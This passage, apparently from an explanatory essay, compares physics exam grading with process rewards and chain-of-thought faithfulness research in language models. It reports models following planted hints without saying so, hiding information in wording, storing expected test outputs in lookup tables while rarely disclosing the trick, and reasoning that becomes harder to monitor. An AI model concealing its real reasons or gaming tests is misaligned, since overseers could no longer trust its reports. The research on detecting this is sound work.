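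The best combination raised the model's F1 score from 0.609 to 0.795. F1 here combines the share of questions answered correctly with the share of given answers that were right. The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers used the same test questions to select the programs and to measure the final result. Five programs chosen at random from the 50 reduced the score to 0.047, so adding criteria can ruin training if nobody tests how they work together.

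The fixed rewards included a crude form of partial credit. An exactly correct number earned 3 points, one within 10% earned 0.9, one within 20% earned 0.5, and any other number lost 1.5. In the falling-stone exercise, a guess of 19 metres would earn 0.9, while Ben's 10 metres would lose 1.5 even though he understood the method. How close a number is to the correct answer is a poor guide to how much of the reasoning was right, although a nearly correct number can be useful to an engineer.

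### Steps that a program can check

Some steps can be checked with fixed rules, which leaves no learned scorer for a model to exploit. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that PRMs bring back a weakness that answer checks had removed, because a PRM only predicts whether a step is good. In its alternative, the model combines predefined operations, each with a specified input type and output type. A program can then check every step against these types without human labels.

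A similar check in physics could compare units. Ana's equation multiplies 10 metres per second squared by 2 seconds, which gives 20 metres per second. The answer should be in metres, so the check would reject her equation even though the number is right. It would accept d = gt², which has the right units but lacks the factor of ½. It would also miss both mistakes in solution D to the whirling-stone problem, because a height measured from the wrong point is still in metres.

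Formal proof checkers such as Lean go much further. They take a claim and proof written in a precise language and accept the proof only if every step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results. The reward can be pass or fail, as with an answer check, but a proof can't pass by making two mistakes that cancel out. A pass shows that the written argument is valid, not that the model found the proof in the order it is written.

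Mahdavi and colleagues point out that models have relatively few formal proofs to learn from, and that people find these proofs harder to read than ordinary ones.

Physics adds the problem of translating a situation into mathematics. A checker could confirm that a pull of 1292 N follows if the stone's energy is conserved and it rises 23 metres above the lowest point of the circle. If a model misreads the question and measures the 23 metres from the release point, the checker could also confirm a pull of 1328 N, because the proof would be valid for that different problem. Someone still has to compare the formal assumptions with the original problem, and physics students often go wrong in setting up the mathematics.

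## Do written steps show how the answer was reached?

Written steps often contain part of the reasoning behind an answer, but they can leave out what determined it. Some physics students settle on an answer first and then write an argument for it. Models sometimes follow a hint in the question but give other reasons for their answer. A grader who sees only the written steps usually can't spot these cases, so researchers interview students, change a model's steps or look inside its network.

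### Students who answer first

In *Designing research-based instructional materials that leverage dual-process theories of reasoning*, Kryjevskaia, Stetzer and colleagues (2020) gave students two questions that need the same physics. In the first, a thin, massless rod is glued to a 50 N block at rest on a table, and the table pushes up on the block with 30 N. Students had to say which way the rod's force on the block acts. Because the block is at rest, the forces on it balance, so the rod must pull up with 20 N.

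In the second question, a magnet weighing 10 N stays still on the side of a refrigerator while a hand pushes it up with 6 N. The vertical forces balance again, so friction must push up with 4 N.

Of the 58 students who got the first question right, 41 got the second one wrong. Most students who missed it wrote that friction acts downwards because it must oppose the hand. Both questions were on the same page, which means many of these students had just balanced the forces on the block.

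Kryjevskaia and colleagues explain this with dual-process theories, in which a fast, automatic process produces an answer and a slower one may or may not check it. A student who has to explain an answer must use the slower process at least a little, but may use it to defend the first answer instead of testing it. In earlier work, some of the same researchers found that students used correct ideas to support the answer they expected but neglected them when those ideas would have refuted it.

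The paired questions show that students had knowledge they did not use. They don't show whether a particular student thought of the rule about friction before choosing an answer or looked for it afterwards, and the written explanation would be the same in both cases.

Better evidence comes from experiments that change the appeal of the intuitive answer. Gette, Kryjevskaia and colleagues (2018), in *Probing student reasoning approaches through the lens of dual-process theories*, modified their teaching on buoyancy to make the intuitive answer less appealing. Students performed significantly better, although their understanding of buoyancy had not improved. Speirs, Stetzer and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring and supporting student reasoning in physics by leveraging dual-process theories*, found that information pointing to the correct reasoning had little effect on students' answers. Information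 that refuted the intuitive answer had a large effect, but only among students who had already shown that they understood the physics.

Gousopoulos (2023), in *Investigating students' scientific reasoning through heuristic and analytical thought processes*, recorded 45 Greek high school students as they thought aloud. One question asked what happens to the distance an object travels if someone throws it horizontally from twice the height. An object thrown at speed v from height h lands at a distance

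s = v√(2h/g),

so doubling the height multiplies the distance by √2, or about 1.4. But 29 students said that the distance doubles. Nine of them had started the calculation correctly and abandoned it one step before the end. One student correctly worked out that the ratio of the two distances is √2, and then wrote that the second distance is twice the first. The student suspected a mathematical mistake but was "pretty sure that the range doubles its value".

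A grader would probably take the last line for an algebra slip. Under the strict marking at Michigan State, the student would lose 20% of the marks for such a slip but all of them for a conceptual error. The recording suggests the student believed the distance was proportional to the height and altered the algebra to fit that belief. Gousopoulos allowed only two minutes per question to bring out intuitive answers, so such cases may be rarer when students have more time.

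### Do written solutions match what students say?

Docktor (2009), in *Development and Validation of a Physics Problem-Solving Assessment Rubric*, compared students' written work with their spoken reasoning while developing the Minnesota rubric. She gave eight students a version of the whirling-stone problem, in which a builder whirls a bag of nails on a string and lets go so the bag flies up to a co-worker. The students had to decide whether the string would hold. Docktor scored their written solutions, interviewed them about their reasoning, and then scored the solutions again using what they had said.

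Most scores stayed the same. Some categories she had marked "not applicable", because the student might have done the work mentally, received the full 5 points once the student explained that work. One student's score for applying physics fell from 5 to 4 because the student said that the bag moved at the same speed all the way round the circle. This is one of the two mistakes in solution D, but it did not show in the student's written solution. Written work can therefore hide such a mistake, as some graders suspected of solution E.

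Docktor concludes that written solutions generally give an accurate but coarse picture of how students solve problems. Her evidence is encouraging but limited. The eight volunteers had above-average grades, and seven of them explained their reasoning only after they had finished, so they may have tidied up or invented some of the explanations. Speech is also hard to score. One researcher found 276 passages in the interviews that matched the rubric's categories, and another found 103.

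All eight students said they would add words to a graded exam solution to help the grader follow it, but only four had added such explanations on their actual final exams. One student planned to put the steps in a logical order because the working was "jumping all over the page". A solution written for a grader may therefore be clearer than the original working but a less accurate record of how the student reached the answer.

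Docktor did the interviews to meet a standard that three American professional associations set in 1999 for educational and psychological tests. The standard asks for evidence that supports the way people interpret test scores. One kind is response-process evidence, which concerns what people did to produce their answers. Agreement between graders can't provide it, because two graders can agree perfectly about a solution that doesn't show the student's thinking.

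How much of this evidence a teacher needs depends on what the mark is supposed to mean. A teacher needs little to mark an argument as clear and correct, but a good deal to claim that the student reasons from physical principles. Similarly, developers who reward steps only to get valid solutions can judge the text as it stands, but those who read a chain of thought to find out why a model gave an answer need evidence that the text shows the actual reason.

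An interview is less helpful with a model than with a student because the model's account of its reasoning is also generated text. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, wrote that it had carried the one when its network had added the numbers another way. But researchers can run tests on a model that they can't run on a student, such as restarting it from the middle of a solution hundreds of times.

### What would make a chain of thought faithful?

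Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) propose three criteria for faithful reasoning in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*. When reasoning is faithful, the prompt affects the answer only through the chain of thought.

A chain of thought C is sufficient if it largely determines the answer A. This means that the conditional entropy H(A | C), the uncertainty about A that remains once we know C, is low.

It is complete if the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer once we know the chain of thought:

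I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C) ≈ 0.

It is necessary if the answer depends causally on it, so that changing the chain of thought changes the answer.

Suppose a chain of thought rules out two of four options and leaves the other two equally likely. The remaining uncertainty about the answer, H(A | C), is 1 bit. If the prompt contains a hint that always settles the choice, the uncertainty given both the prompt and the chain of thought, H(A | P, C), is 0. The difference is 1 bit, so the chain of thought is incomplete, because the hint decided the answer without its influence passing through the text.

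These criteria can miss a rationalisation, because they test whether the answer came through the text but not why the model wrote that text. Suppose the hint leads the model to write a plausible but unsound argument ending "so the answer is B", and the model then copies B from that last line. The text determines the answer, so both entropies are 0 and the text counts as sufficient and complete. It also counts as necessary, because changing the last line would change the answer. But a reader would not learn from the text that the hint had led to the argument.

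Jia and colleagues estimate sufficiency by showing the chain of thought to a second model and measuring how uncertain it is about the answer. For the other criteria, they measure how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each token's internal representation:

necessity score = sensitivity to the chain of thought / sensitivity to all tokens.

The same fraction for the prompt indicates how far the answer bypasses the chain of thought.

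They checked these measures on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, using cases in which a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The uncertainty and sensitivity measures also ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful. Another measure of necessity, which blocks the answer's access to the chain of thought, gave the opposite ranking. With only two models, a random ranking would be right half the time, so this check is weak evidence for the measures that ranked them correctly.

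### Planting a hint

In the most common test, researchers add a hint to a question, look for cases where the model changes its answer to match, and check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. Miles Turpin and colleagues used this test in 2023 and found that models often followed cues, such as an answer attributed to an expert, without mentioning them. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

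*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 openly available reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. One hint only reordered the options, so Young left it out of the main analysis. With the other five, the models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint.

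| Hint | Answers changed | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7%, but it ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used for each token did not predict its rate.

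The rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young also tried a method that accepted any matching phrase, such as a reference to what the professor believes, and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three AI judges. This raised the overall rate to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. A model might mention that a professor favours B, claim to work the problem out independently and then choose B, without ever saying that it relied on the hint.

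DeepSeek-R1's rate in Young's experiment was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests several possible reasons for the difference, including more explicit hints, a more lenient judge and changes to the model. A single percentage therefore can't be treated as a fixed property of a model.

It also matters which text the grader sees. In a rough keyword search, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but in only 28.6% of their final responses to users. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its final responses. Young describes this as suppression, though a short answer leaves out most of the working anyway. Like a tidied exam solution, a final response can be correct and clear without recording what determined the answer.

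A planted hint can expose a serious omission in the chain of thought because the researchers know what they added to the prompt. It is less certain that the hint changed the answer in any individual case, since Young ran each question only once without a hint and some answers might have changed anyway. A chain of thought that acknowledges the hint may also still be unfaithful elsewhere.

### Cutting the reasoning short

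Researchers can also stop a model partway through its reasoning and ask for the answer. If the answer is the same after two steps as after six, the model did not need to write the last four. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested Claude models this way and by changing the reasoning text in several other ways. They found that how much the reasoning influenced the answer varied greatly between tasks.

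The model may normally use the missing steps even if its answer doesn't change without them. When it has to answer early, it may do internally the calculation it would otherwise do in writing. Similarly, a student who can finish a problem mentally may still have worked it out on paper.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* uses a version in which the model can keep reasoning after the cut. The researchers restarted the model 50 times from each point in a solution and counted how often it reached its original final answer. A step's importance is how much it changes the chance of reaching that answer, just as a progress reward measures how much a step changes the chance of reaching a correct one.

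In one geometry solution, the model twice considered whether it had made an error. The two steps looked equally important, but one did not change the chance of a correct answer, while the other uncovered a wrong sign and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

Steps like the second one were rare. When Qwen3-1.7B solved mathematics problems with its longer "thinking mode" switched off, only about 2% of steps clearly changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. AI judges could seldom pick out these steps from the text. Models trained for the task did better, but mainly on solutions with wrong answers. Among the 0.5% of steps these models ranked highest, 55% to 60% mattered in solutions with wrong answers, compared with 8% to 16% in solutions with correct answers.

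This is a problem for anyone trying to find the decisive step in a correct solution by reading it. It matters less for a PRM that only checks whether steps are valid, because a step can be valid but unimportant by this measure.

A step can even be essential to the answer and still score zero for importance. Suppose a model always recalls d = ½gt² when it solves the falling-stone exercise. Its chance of answering 20 metres is 100% both before and after it writes the equation, so the equation has no measured importance, although the model may use it every time.

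For the same reason, a high chance of reaching the correct answer at the start does not show that the model already knows it. In the paper, Qwen3-1.7B was more likely than not to reach the correct answer from start to finish in 61% of its solutions with thinking mode on, compared with 24% with it off. The paper concludes that these problems were effectively solved before the response began. But each of the 50 restarts included new written reasoning, which the model may have needed to reach the answer.

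### Inserting an error

If a model uses its written steps, an error in one of them should affect the answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took solutions that a model had got right, put an error in one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The model could ignore the error, correct it explicitly or follow it to a wrong answer.

Physics examiners see something similar when they carry an error forward. If the student who misread the car's speed as 400 gets later values that all fit 400, they almost certainly used the number on the page. A student who writes 400 but then gets the force for 450 may have copied the force, or may have noticed the misreading without crossing it out.

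The table shows how often three models followed the inserted errors. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard contains difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

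Gemma followed inserted errors more often on tasks it found harder. Its accuracy without inserted errors was 86.5% on GSM8K, 74.8% on MMLU and 57.9% on BIG-Bench Hard. Llama showed the same pattern. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was built for reasoning, rarely followed errors on any of the tasks and often corrected them in writing.

The GSM8K errors changed numbers, while most of the other errors changed arguments, so Jia and Mu also compared similar errors on easy and hard arithmetic. Gemma followed 3.9% of the changed numbers on GSM8K and 64.5% on difficult arithmetic problems. In a statistical model of all the results, task difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and error type for 0.8%. These figures understate how much error type can matter, because on the same difficult problems Gemma followed only 18.6% of the errors that changed an argument.

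The results for BIG-Bench Hard are probably too high. When people checked a random sample, they found that Gemma had followed the error in 24% of cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. The tasks still ranked in the same order, with human figures of 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K.

When a model follows an error inserted into its written steps, the text is clearly influencing the answer, but the result is ambiguous when the model ignores the error. Gemma silently ignored 94.5% of the errors on GSM8K, but it still had the original question and could redo an easy calculation. Its original solution might have been an accurate record of how it first reached the answer. Jia and Mu point out that their test measures only the text's influence on the answer, not whether the text reflects the computation inside the model.

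The test also distinguishes faithfulness from validity. A model that follows a wrong step to a wrong answer is using its written reasoning, while one that ignores the mistake may be more accurate but harder to understand from its written steps.

### Removing or rewording steps

Deleting one step while keeping the others tests whether the model needs that step. But the other steps often contain the same information, so an unchanged answer may mean only that the deleted step was redundant. For example, if someone deletes "d = ½gt²" from a solution but leaves "½ × 10 × 4", the model can still finish the calculation.

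Lanham and colleagues paraphrased the reasoning to test for a different problem, which is information hidden in the wording. Models can hide information in a text's word choice or arrangement so that another model can use it but a human reader can't see it. If the answer changes when the meaning stays the same, the original wording mattered in a way a reader would have missed. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on hidden information, but the model may have ignored the reasoning altogether.

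### Looking inside the network

A model processes each token through a series of layers, and the numbers each layer produces are called activations. Researchers can replace the activations at a written step to change what the model represents there without changing the visible text.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested whether a model's answer depends on its written steps, using chains of invented facts. A prompt might state that X's friend is Y and Y's teacher is Z, then ask for the teacher of X's friend. The names were nonsense words, so the model could not have learned the answers in training. It had to write down each intermediate name.

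The researchers then changed one fact so that a particular step gave a different name. They recorded the activations where the model wrote that name and inserted them at the same step of the original solution. If the model used the step, its final answer should change to a specific new one determined by the other facts in the prompt. The test can therefore distinguish a model that uses the step from one that is merely confused by the inserted activations.

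For Qwen3-4B, 76.9% of these replacements produced the predicted answer. Inserting the same activations at a random position did so 11.3% of the time. Replacing the activations of the fact in the prompt worked in 83% of cases, so the written steps influenced the answer nearly as much as the facts themselves.

Changing the visible name instead of the activations produced the predicted answer more often, in 88.2% of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing text overstates how faithful the reasoning is. They may be right, but some of the gap may come from an incomplete replacement of the activations. A new word in the text affects every layer, while the researchers replaced activations at only one layer, after earlier layers had already processed the original word.

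Compared with editing text, this method gives stronger evidence that the network uses what a step represents, but it doesn't show that the text mentions everything else the network used. Tracing a whole computation, as Lindsey and colleagues did for addition, comes closer to showing this, but it takes a lot of work for each example.

### Do hard problems force models to reason in writing?

In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues took a more hopeful view, arguing that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. A model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, so on a long problem it may have to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as a person does when multiplying two six-digit numbers on paper.

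Two of the experiments broadly support this. Gemma followed inserted errors more often on harder tasks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* found that solutions to AIME problems almost always contained at least one step that clearly changed the chance of reaching the final answer, and that fewer solutions to easier problems did.

But difficulty can also make a model follow its text because it lacks the knowledge to spot an error. Within MMLU, the share of inserted errors that Gemma followed ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in questions about global facts. Recalling a fact does not take a long calculation, so Gemma may simply have accepted a confident false statement that it could not check, as a student might copy a wrong number from a neighbour.

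The experiment with invented facts is harder to reconcile with the argument. As the chains grew from two links to six, the share of steps that Qwen3-4B used stayed between 75% and 79%. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, it fell from 68.4% to 29.7%, although longer chains should have made written steps more necessary. The researchers tested only correct solutions in the required format, which left 120 of the smaller model's 250 solutions. The remaining six-link solutions may have been unusual. Even so, a problem can be hard for a model without the model relying on every step it writes.

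Emmons and colleagues' argument applies best when a model can't reach the answer without writing. Most hint experiments put the answer in the prompt, so the model can reach it without writing, and the omissions found there don't refute the argument. But the argument doesn't rule out every omission, because a model that has to write out a long calculation could still leave out why it chose the method. The student who forced the distance to double did most of the calculation on paper but didn't write down the belief that determined the last line.

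### What does a hint experiment imply for a physics derivation?

The models in Young's experiment failed to acknowledge about 30% of the hints that changed their answers. The written hints changed the answer in about a third of the runs that included one, so about one run in ten ended with an unacknowledged change. Ordinary physics exercises also contain no planted answer, so the 30% figure is not an estimate of how many ordinary derivations are unfaithful.

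A hint can also change the kind of reasoning a model does, so results from tests with hints are a poor guide to how it reasons without them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports a test in which Qwen3-1.7B judged who was in the wrong in 100 everyday disputes. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one step that clearly affected the answer. With a hint, only 15% did, because the model was nearly certain to give the suggested answer from the start.

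They are more relevant to "show that" questions, where the prompt states the result. If a question asks a model to show that the pull on the whirling stone's string is about 1300 N, the model can adjust its working until it gets that number. A well-known problem poses a similar risk because the model may remember the answer.

For a derivation without such cues, inserting an error would be more informative. In the whirling-stone problem, the square of the stone's speed at the lowest point is 2 × 10 × 23 = 460. Suppose a researcher changes this to 400 in the model's working and lets it continue. If the model uses the written value, the pull becomes

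T = 18 × (1 + 400 / (10 × 0.65)) ≈ 1126 N.

An answer of 1126 N would show that the model calculated the pull from the altered number in its working. If it still answered 1292 N without mentioning the change, it might have recalculated the speed, remembered the answer or ignored its working. The researcher could then change the stone's weight in the question to help rule out a remembered answer.

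Neither change would show why the model used conservation of energy. It might have recognised that the string does no work on the stone, or it might have matched the question to a similar one from its training. To find this out about a student, a teacher could ask why the string's pull leaves the energy unchanged, or set a problem in which the pull changes it. Setting such a problem also works for models, because it tests what they can do and doesn't rely on their account of how they did it.

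## Does the choice of reward change how truthful the written steps are?

Rewarding valid steps can make a model's written reasoning more valid without making it more faithful, because the grader scores the text and has no access to how the model got the answer. Outcome rewards have made the answer depend more on the written steps in some tasks and less in others. Training the link between the text and the answer looks more promising, but most of the evidence comes from small models.

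### Two paths to an answer

A model can get from a prompt to an answer in two ways:

through the text: prompt → written steps → answer

directly: prompt → answer.

On the direct path, the network reaches its answer without using the written steps, by copying a hint, recalling a familiar problem or doing the calculation internally. Suppose the falling-stone exercise comes with a note saying that a professor got 20 metres. The table shows four possible responses and the reward each would receive.

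| What the model does | Faithful? | Outcome reward | Reward for valid steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes d = ½gt² and calculates 20 m from it | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Writes d = ½gt² but takes 20 m from the note | No | 1 | 1 |
| Writes d = gt and calculates 20 m from it | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Writes that it trusts the professor and takes 20 m from the note | Yes | 1 | 0 |

An outcome reward strengthens whichever path led to the correct answer, while a reward for valid steps strengthens only the first half of the text path, from the prompt to the steps. A derivation the model ignored gets the same reward as one it used, and gets more reward than an honest admission.

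The first two responses could match word for word, so a grader reading one at a time could not tell them apart. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that many failures of language models appear only when someone compares responses to related prompts. Here, a researcher could change the professor's number to 25 and see whether the answer changes.

Outcome rewards should favour the text path when the direct path doesn't work. The lower bound that Fan and colleagues proved for written critiques is consistent with this. If a model can predict the outcome from the input alone, little uncertainty remains, and the text doesn't have to contain information about the steps.

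### What happens under outcome rewards?

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B on 40 reasoning tasks and measured the causal importance and sufficiency of its reasoning before and after training. To measure causal importance, they cut the reasoning short at each token and compared the probability of the final answer at that point with its probability after the full reasoning. A score near 0 means that the answer was effectively fixed before the model wrote any reasoning. To measure sufficiency, they deleted the answer from the reasoning and had a second model infer it, with and without seeing the question. The reasoning was sufficient if the second model gave the same answer both times.

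Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. In geometry, the model learned to write out slopes and line equations that it then used. When it had to rearrange grids of numbers, its accuracy could improve while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

Like other tests that cut the reasoning short, this one can underestimate how much a model normally relies on its text. Yu and colleagues also trained the model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both scores had ended low, this worked about as well as training with reasoning, and was 5 points more accurate on average. On tasks where either score had ended high, training with reasoning was 18 points more accurate. Outcome rewards seem to have made the model rely more on its written reasoning mainly on tasks where it needed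 to.

*Do models say what they learn?*, an unfinished study posted online, gives a simple example of the direct path. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to copy biased loan decisions, such as approving every Canadian applicant, learned to decide by nationality but rarely mentioned it in its reasoning.

Reasoning can also become more useful to a reader without having more influence on the answer. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) tracked monitorability, or how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from its chain of thought. Outcome training improved monitorability with some training datasets but not with others. The paper links the gains to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, and finds no increase in how much the answers depend on the reasoning.

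### Where does the 10-to-14-point drop come from?

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) states that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) lowers faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while maintaining accuracy. It cites *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026), whose figures come from publicly released versions of two models. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each version was faithful. "Imitation" means training on worked solutions.

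| Training after the base model | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Imitation | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 58.7% | Not reported |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

The drops of 13.7 and 10.5 points are the differences between the second and last rows. Reinforcement learning alone left MiMo-7B's faithfulness almost unchanged, so the results don't show that outcome rewards lower faithfulness in general.

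Han and colleagues started the model's reasoning with a flawed argument for a different answer and let it continue. To count as faithful, the model had to change either the conclusion of its reasoning or its answer, and avoid contradicting itself without explanation. A model that silently returned to its original answer failed, but by the paper's formula, so did one that openly identified the flaw and returned to its original conclusion. Training that makes a model better at catching errors could therefore lower its faithfulness score. In the main test of 12 models, however, most failures involved unexplained contradictions, which are a real fault.

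In their own experiment, Basu and Chakraborty found evidence for the opposite. They deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and counted how often the answer changed.

| Model | Judging film reviews | Grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 91.3% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks was the strongest predictor of faithfulness in their sample. But the models they compared differ in many ways besides the reward. The 32B version of DeepSeek-R1 learned by imitating the full R1's solutions, so its results are better evidence about imitation than about reinforcement learning. They also relied on Grok-4's behavior to class its reasoning mode as not trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which makes the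 argument partly circular.

The two tests can disagree without either being wrong, since a model could depend on its own steps and still reject a planted argument. Yu and colleagues compared the same model before and after training, so their mixed results are better evidence about the effect of the reward.

There is less evidence about process rewards. Han and colleagues used an existing reward for laying out reasoning in steps to score responses from four DeepSeek models. Responses with unexplained contradictions averaged 0.67 and consistent ones 0.63, although for two of the four models the consistent responses scored higher. None of these experiments trained a model on the scores of a process reward model (PRM) and then measured faithfulness.

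### Can developers train faithfulness directly?

Some methods described as training faithfulness mostly train validity. *FaithRL* (2026), for example, gives credit to steps that the evidence supports. For models that search for information, *Beyond Correctness* (2025) comes closer to rewarding the link between reasoning and answer. One of its rewards checks whether the exact answer appears in the reasoning, but a model could pass by getting the answer some other way and then writing it into the reasoning.

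Jia and colleagues, whose criteria for faithful reasoning treat it as a flow of information through the text, left the reward alone. Their models still earned it for correct answers or for code that passed tests. The researchers changed how the training algorithm turned the reward into changes in the network, using four methods:

- The update mask hides the prompt from the answer while the algorithm calculates the update, so information from the prompt has to pass through the written steps.
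- The gradient mask lets the answer use the prompt as usual but stops training from strengthening that direct connection.
- CoT Gradient lets only the tokens in the chain of thought contribute directly to changes in the network.
- FACT disturbs the network's internal representation of the prompt, which makes direct shortcuts less dependable.

They first trained a 1-billion-parameter model on arithmetic problems with a professor's guess attached. The guess was right 75% of the time, so a model could reach 75% accuracy by copying it. Under ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses but seldom included the guessed number in its reasoning. All four methods made the number appear there much more often. CoT Gradient also made the model considerably more accurate when the guess was wrong.

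The number written in the reasoning might not have affected the answer, so the researchers changed the number either there or in the prompt. After ordinary training, changing it in the prompt had the larger effect on the answer, but with three of the methods, changing it in the reasoning had a similar or larger effect.

In another experiment, models had to repair faulty programs and were rewarded for passing visible tests. They learned to store the expected outputs in a lookup table. This passed nearly all the visible tests, but only about 32% of solutions passed hidden ones. After ordinary training, the models almost never revealed the trick in their reasoning. Three of the methods made them reveal it much more often, but they kept using it.

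The third experiment tested whether the benefit would carry over when hints appeared only at test time. Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics without hints, then tested it with wrong hints added. Models trained with CoT Gradient followed the hints about as often as models trained the ordinary way. When the models followed a hint, it appeared in the reasoning about 90% of the time with CoT Gradient, but less and less often with ordinary training.

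Accuracy without hints was the same for both, so the main drawbacks were computing power and complexity. The two masks add memory and computation that grow with the square of the text's length, which made the masks impractical for the 7-billion-parameter model. CoT Gradient needs less computing power than the masks but is harder to implement than ordinary training.

Yu and colleagues changed the reward instead, adding a bonus for either causal importance or sufficiency. Each bonus generally improved both properties and left accuracy about the same. A model could raise its sufficiency score by repeating the question in its reasoning, but the gains remained when the researchers removed such repetition. A model might also earn the bonus for causal importance just by learning not to commit to an answer when someone cuts its reasoning short.

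They also tried imitation on eight tasks where both scores had been close to zero. An older OpenAI model, o3-mini, wrote solutions as if teaching a student, and the smaller model learned from these before training with outcome rewards. With 64 solutions, causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency at about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. Accuracy also improved when there were enough solutions.

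Basu and Chakraborty propose rewarding a model when deleting a step changes its answer. That could discourage useful checking, because a model that works out a result twice can still reach the same answer when one of the calculations is deleted.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe a way to reward reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The reward needs neither labels nor a second model to monitor the reasoning. They tested it on three models whose reasoning earlier training had made harder to monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. Like Jia and colleagues' criteria, though, this reward may not catch a rationalisation.

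### Should developers grade the chain of thought?

OpenAI has found that penalising unwanted content in reasoning text can remove the content without removing the behaviour it describes. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that if only the final output affects the reward, training puts little pressure on a model to make its chain of thought look good, so the text may reveal an intention that the model would hide in its output. This suggests leaving the chain of thought unrewarded and asking for a separate written solution when a grader needs to see the argument.

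Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, tested a similar arrangement on factual questions, grading the whole chain of thought, only the answer, or a summary the model wrote after reasoning. Grading the whole chain helped when the model had a document to work from but hurt on one set of open questions. The researchers suspect that the grader treated tentative steps as final claims.

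They preferred grading the summary, but their results don't clearly favour it. Grading only the answer produced more fully accurate responses in four of six comparisons, across two models and three tests of long answers. They measured factual accuracy, so the experiment can't show which grading method kept the reasoning most faithful.

Keeping the chain of thought out of the reward is also difficult in practice. Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of episodes, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Redwood argues that this significantly reduces confidence in what the model's reasoning reveals. OpenAI had a similar accident and concluded that it probably had little effect. In Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences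 of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer wrote that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern added by the accident.

Korbak and colleagues think that supervising the reasoning itself could teach models to reason more safely and help people oversee tasks whose results are hard to judge. They say developers might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability for a large improvement in a model's behaviour. They call for more research and do not propose banning such supervision.

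The written steps may become less informative even if no one grades them. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning can also give models more control over what their chains of thought contain. OpenAI expects monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that safety researchers already see less visible reasoning in OpenAI's Astra.

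The strongest objection to grading the chain of thought applies to rewards for what the text says, because a model can earn them by changing the text alone. It applies less to training that makes the answer depend on the text. This is why Jia and colleagues' results are encouraging. However, their largest model had only 12 billion parameters, and much more capable models may find ways around such training.

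### Scratch paper and submitted solutions

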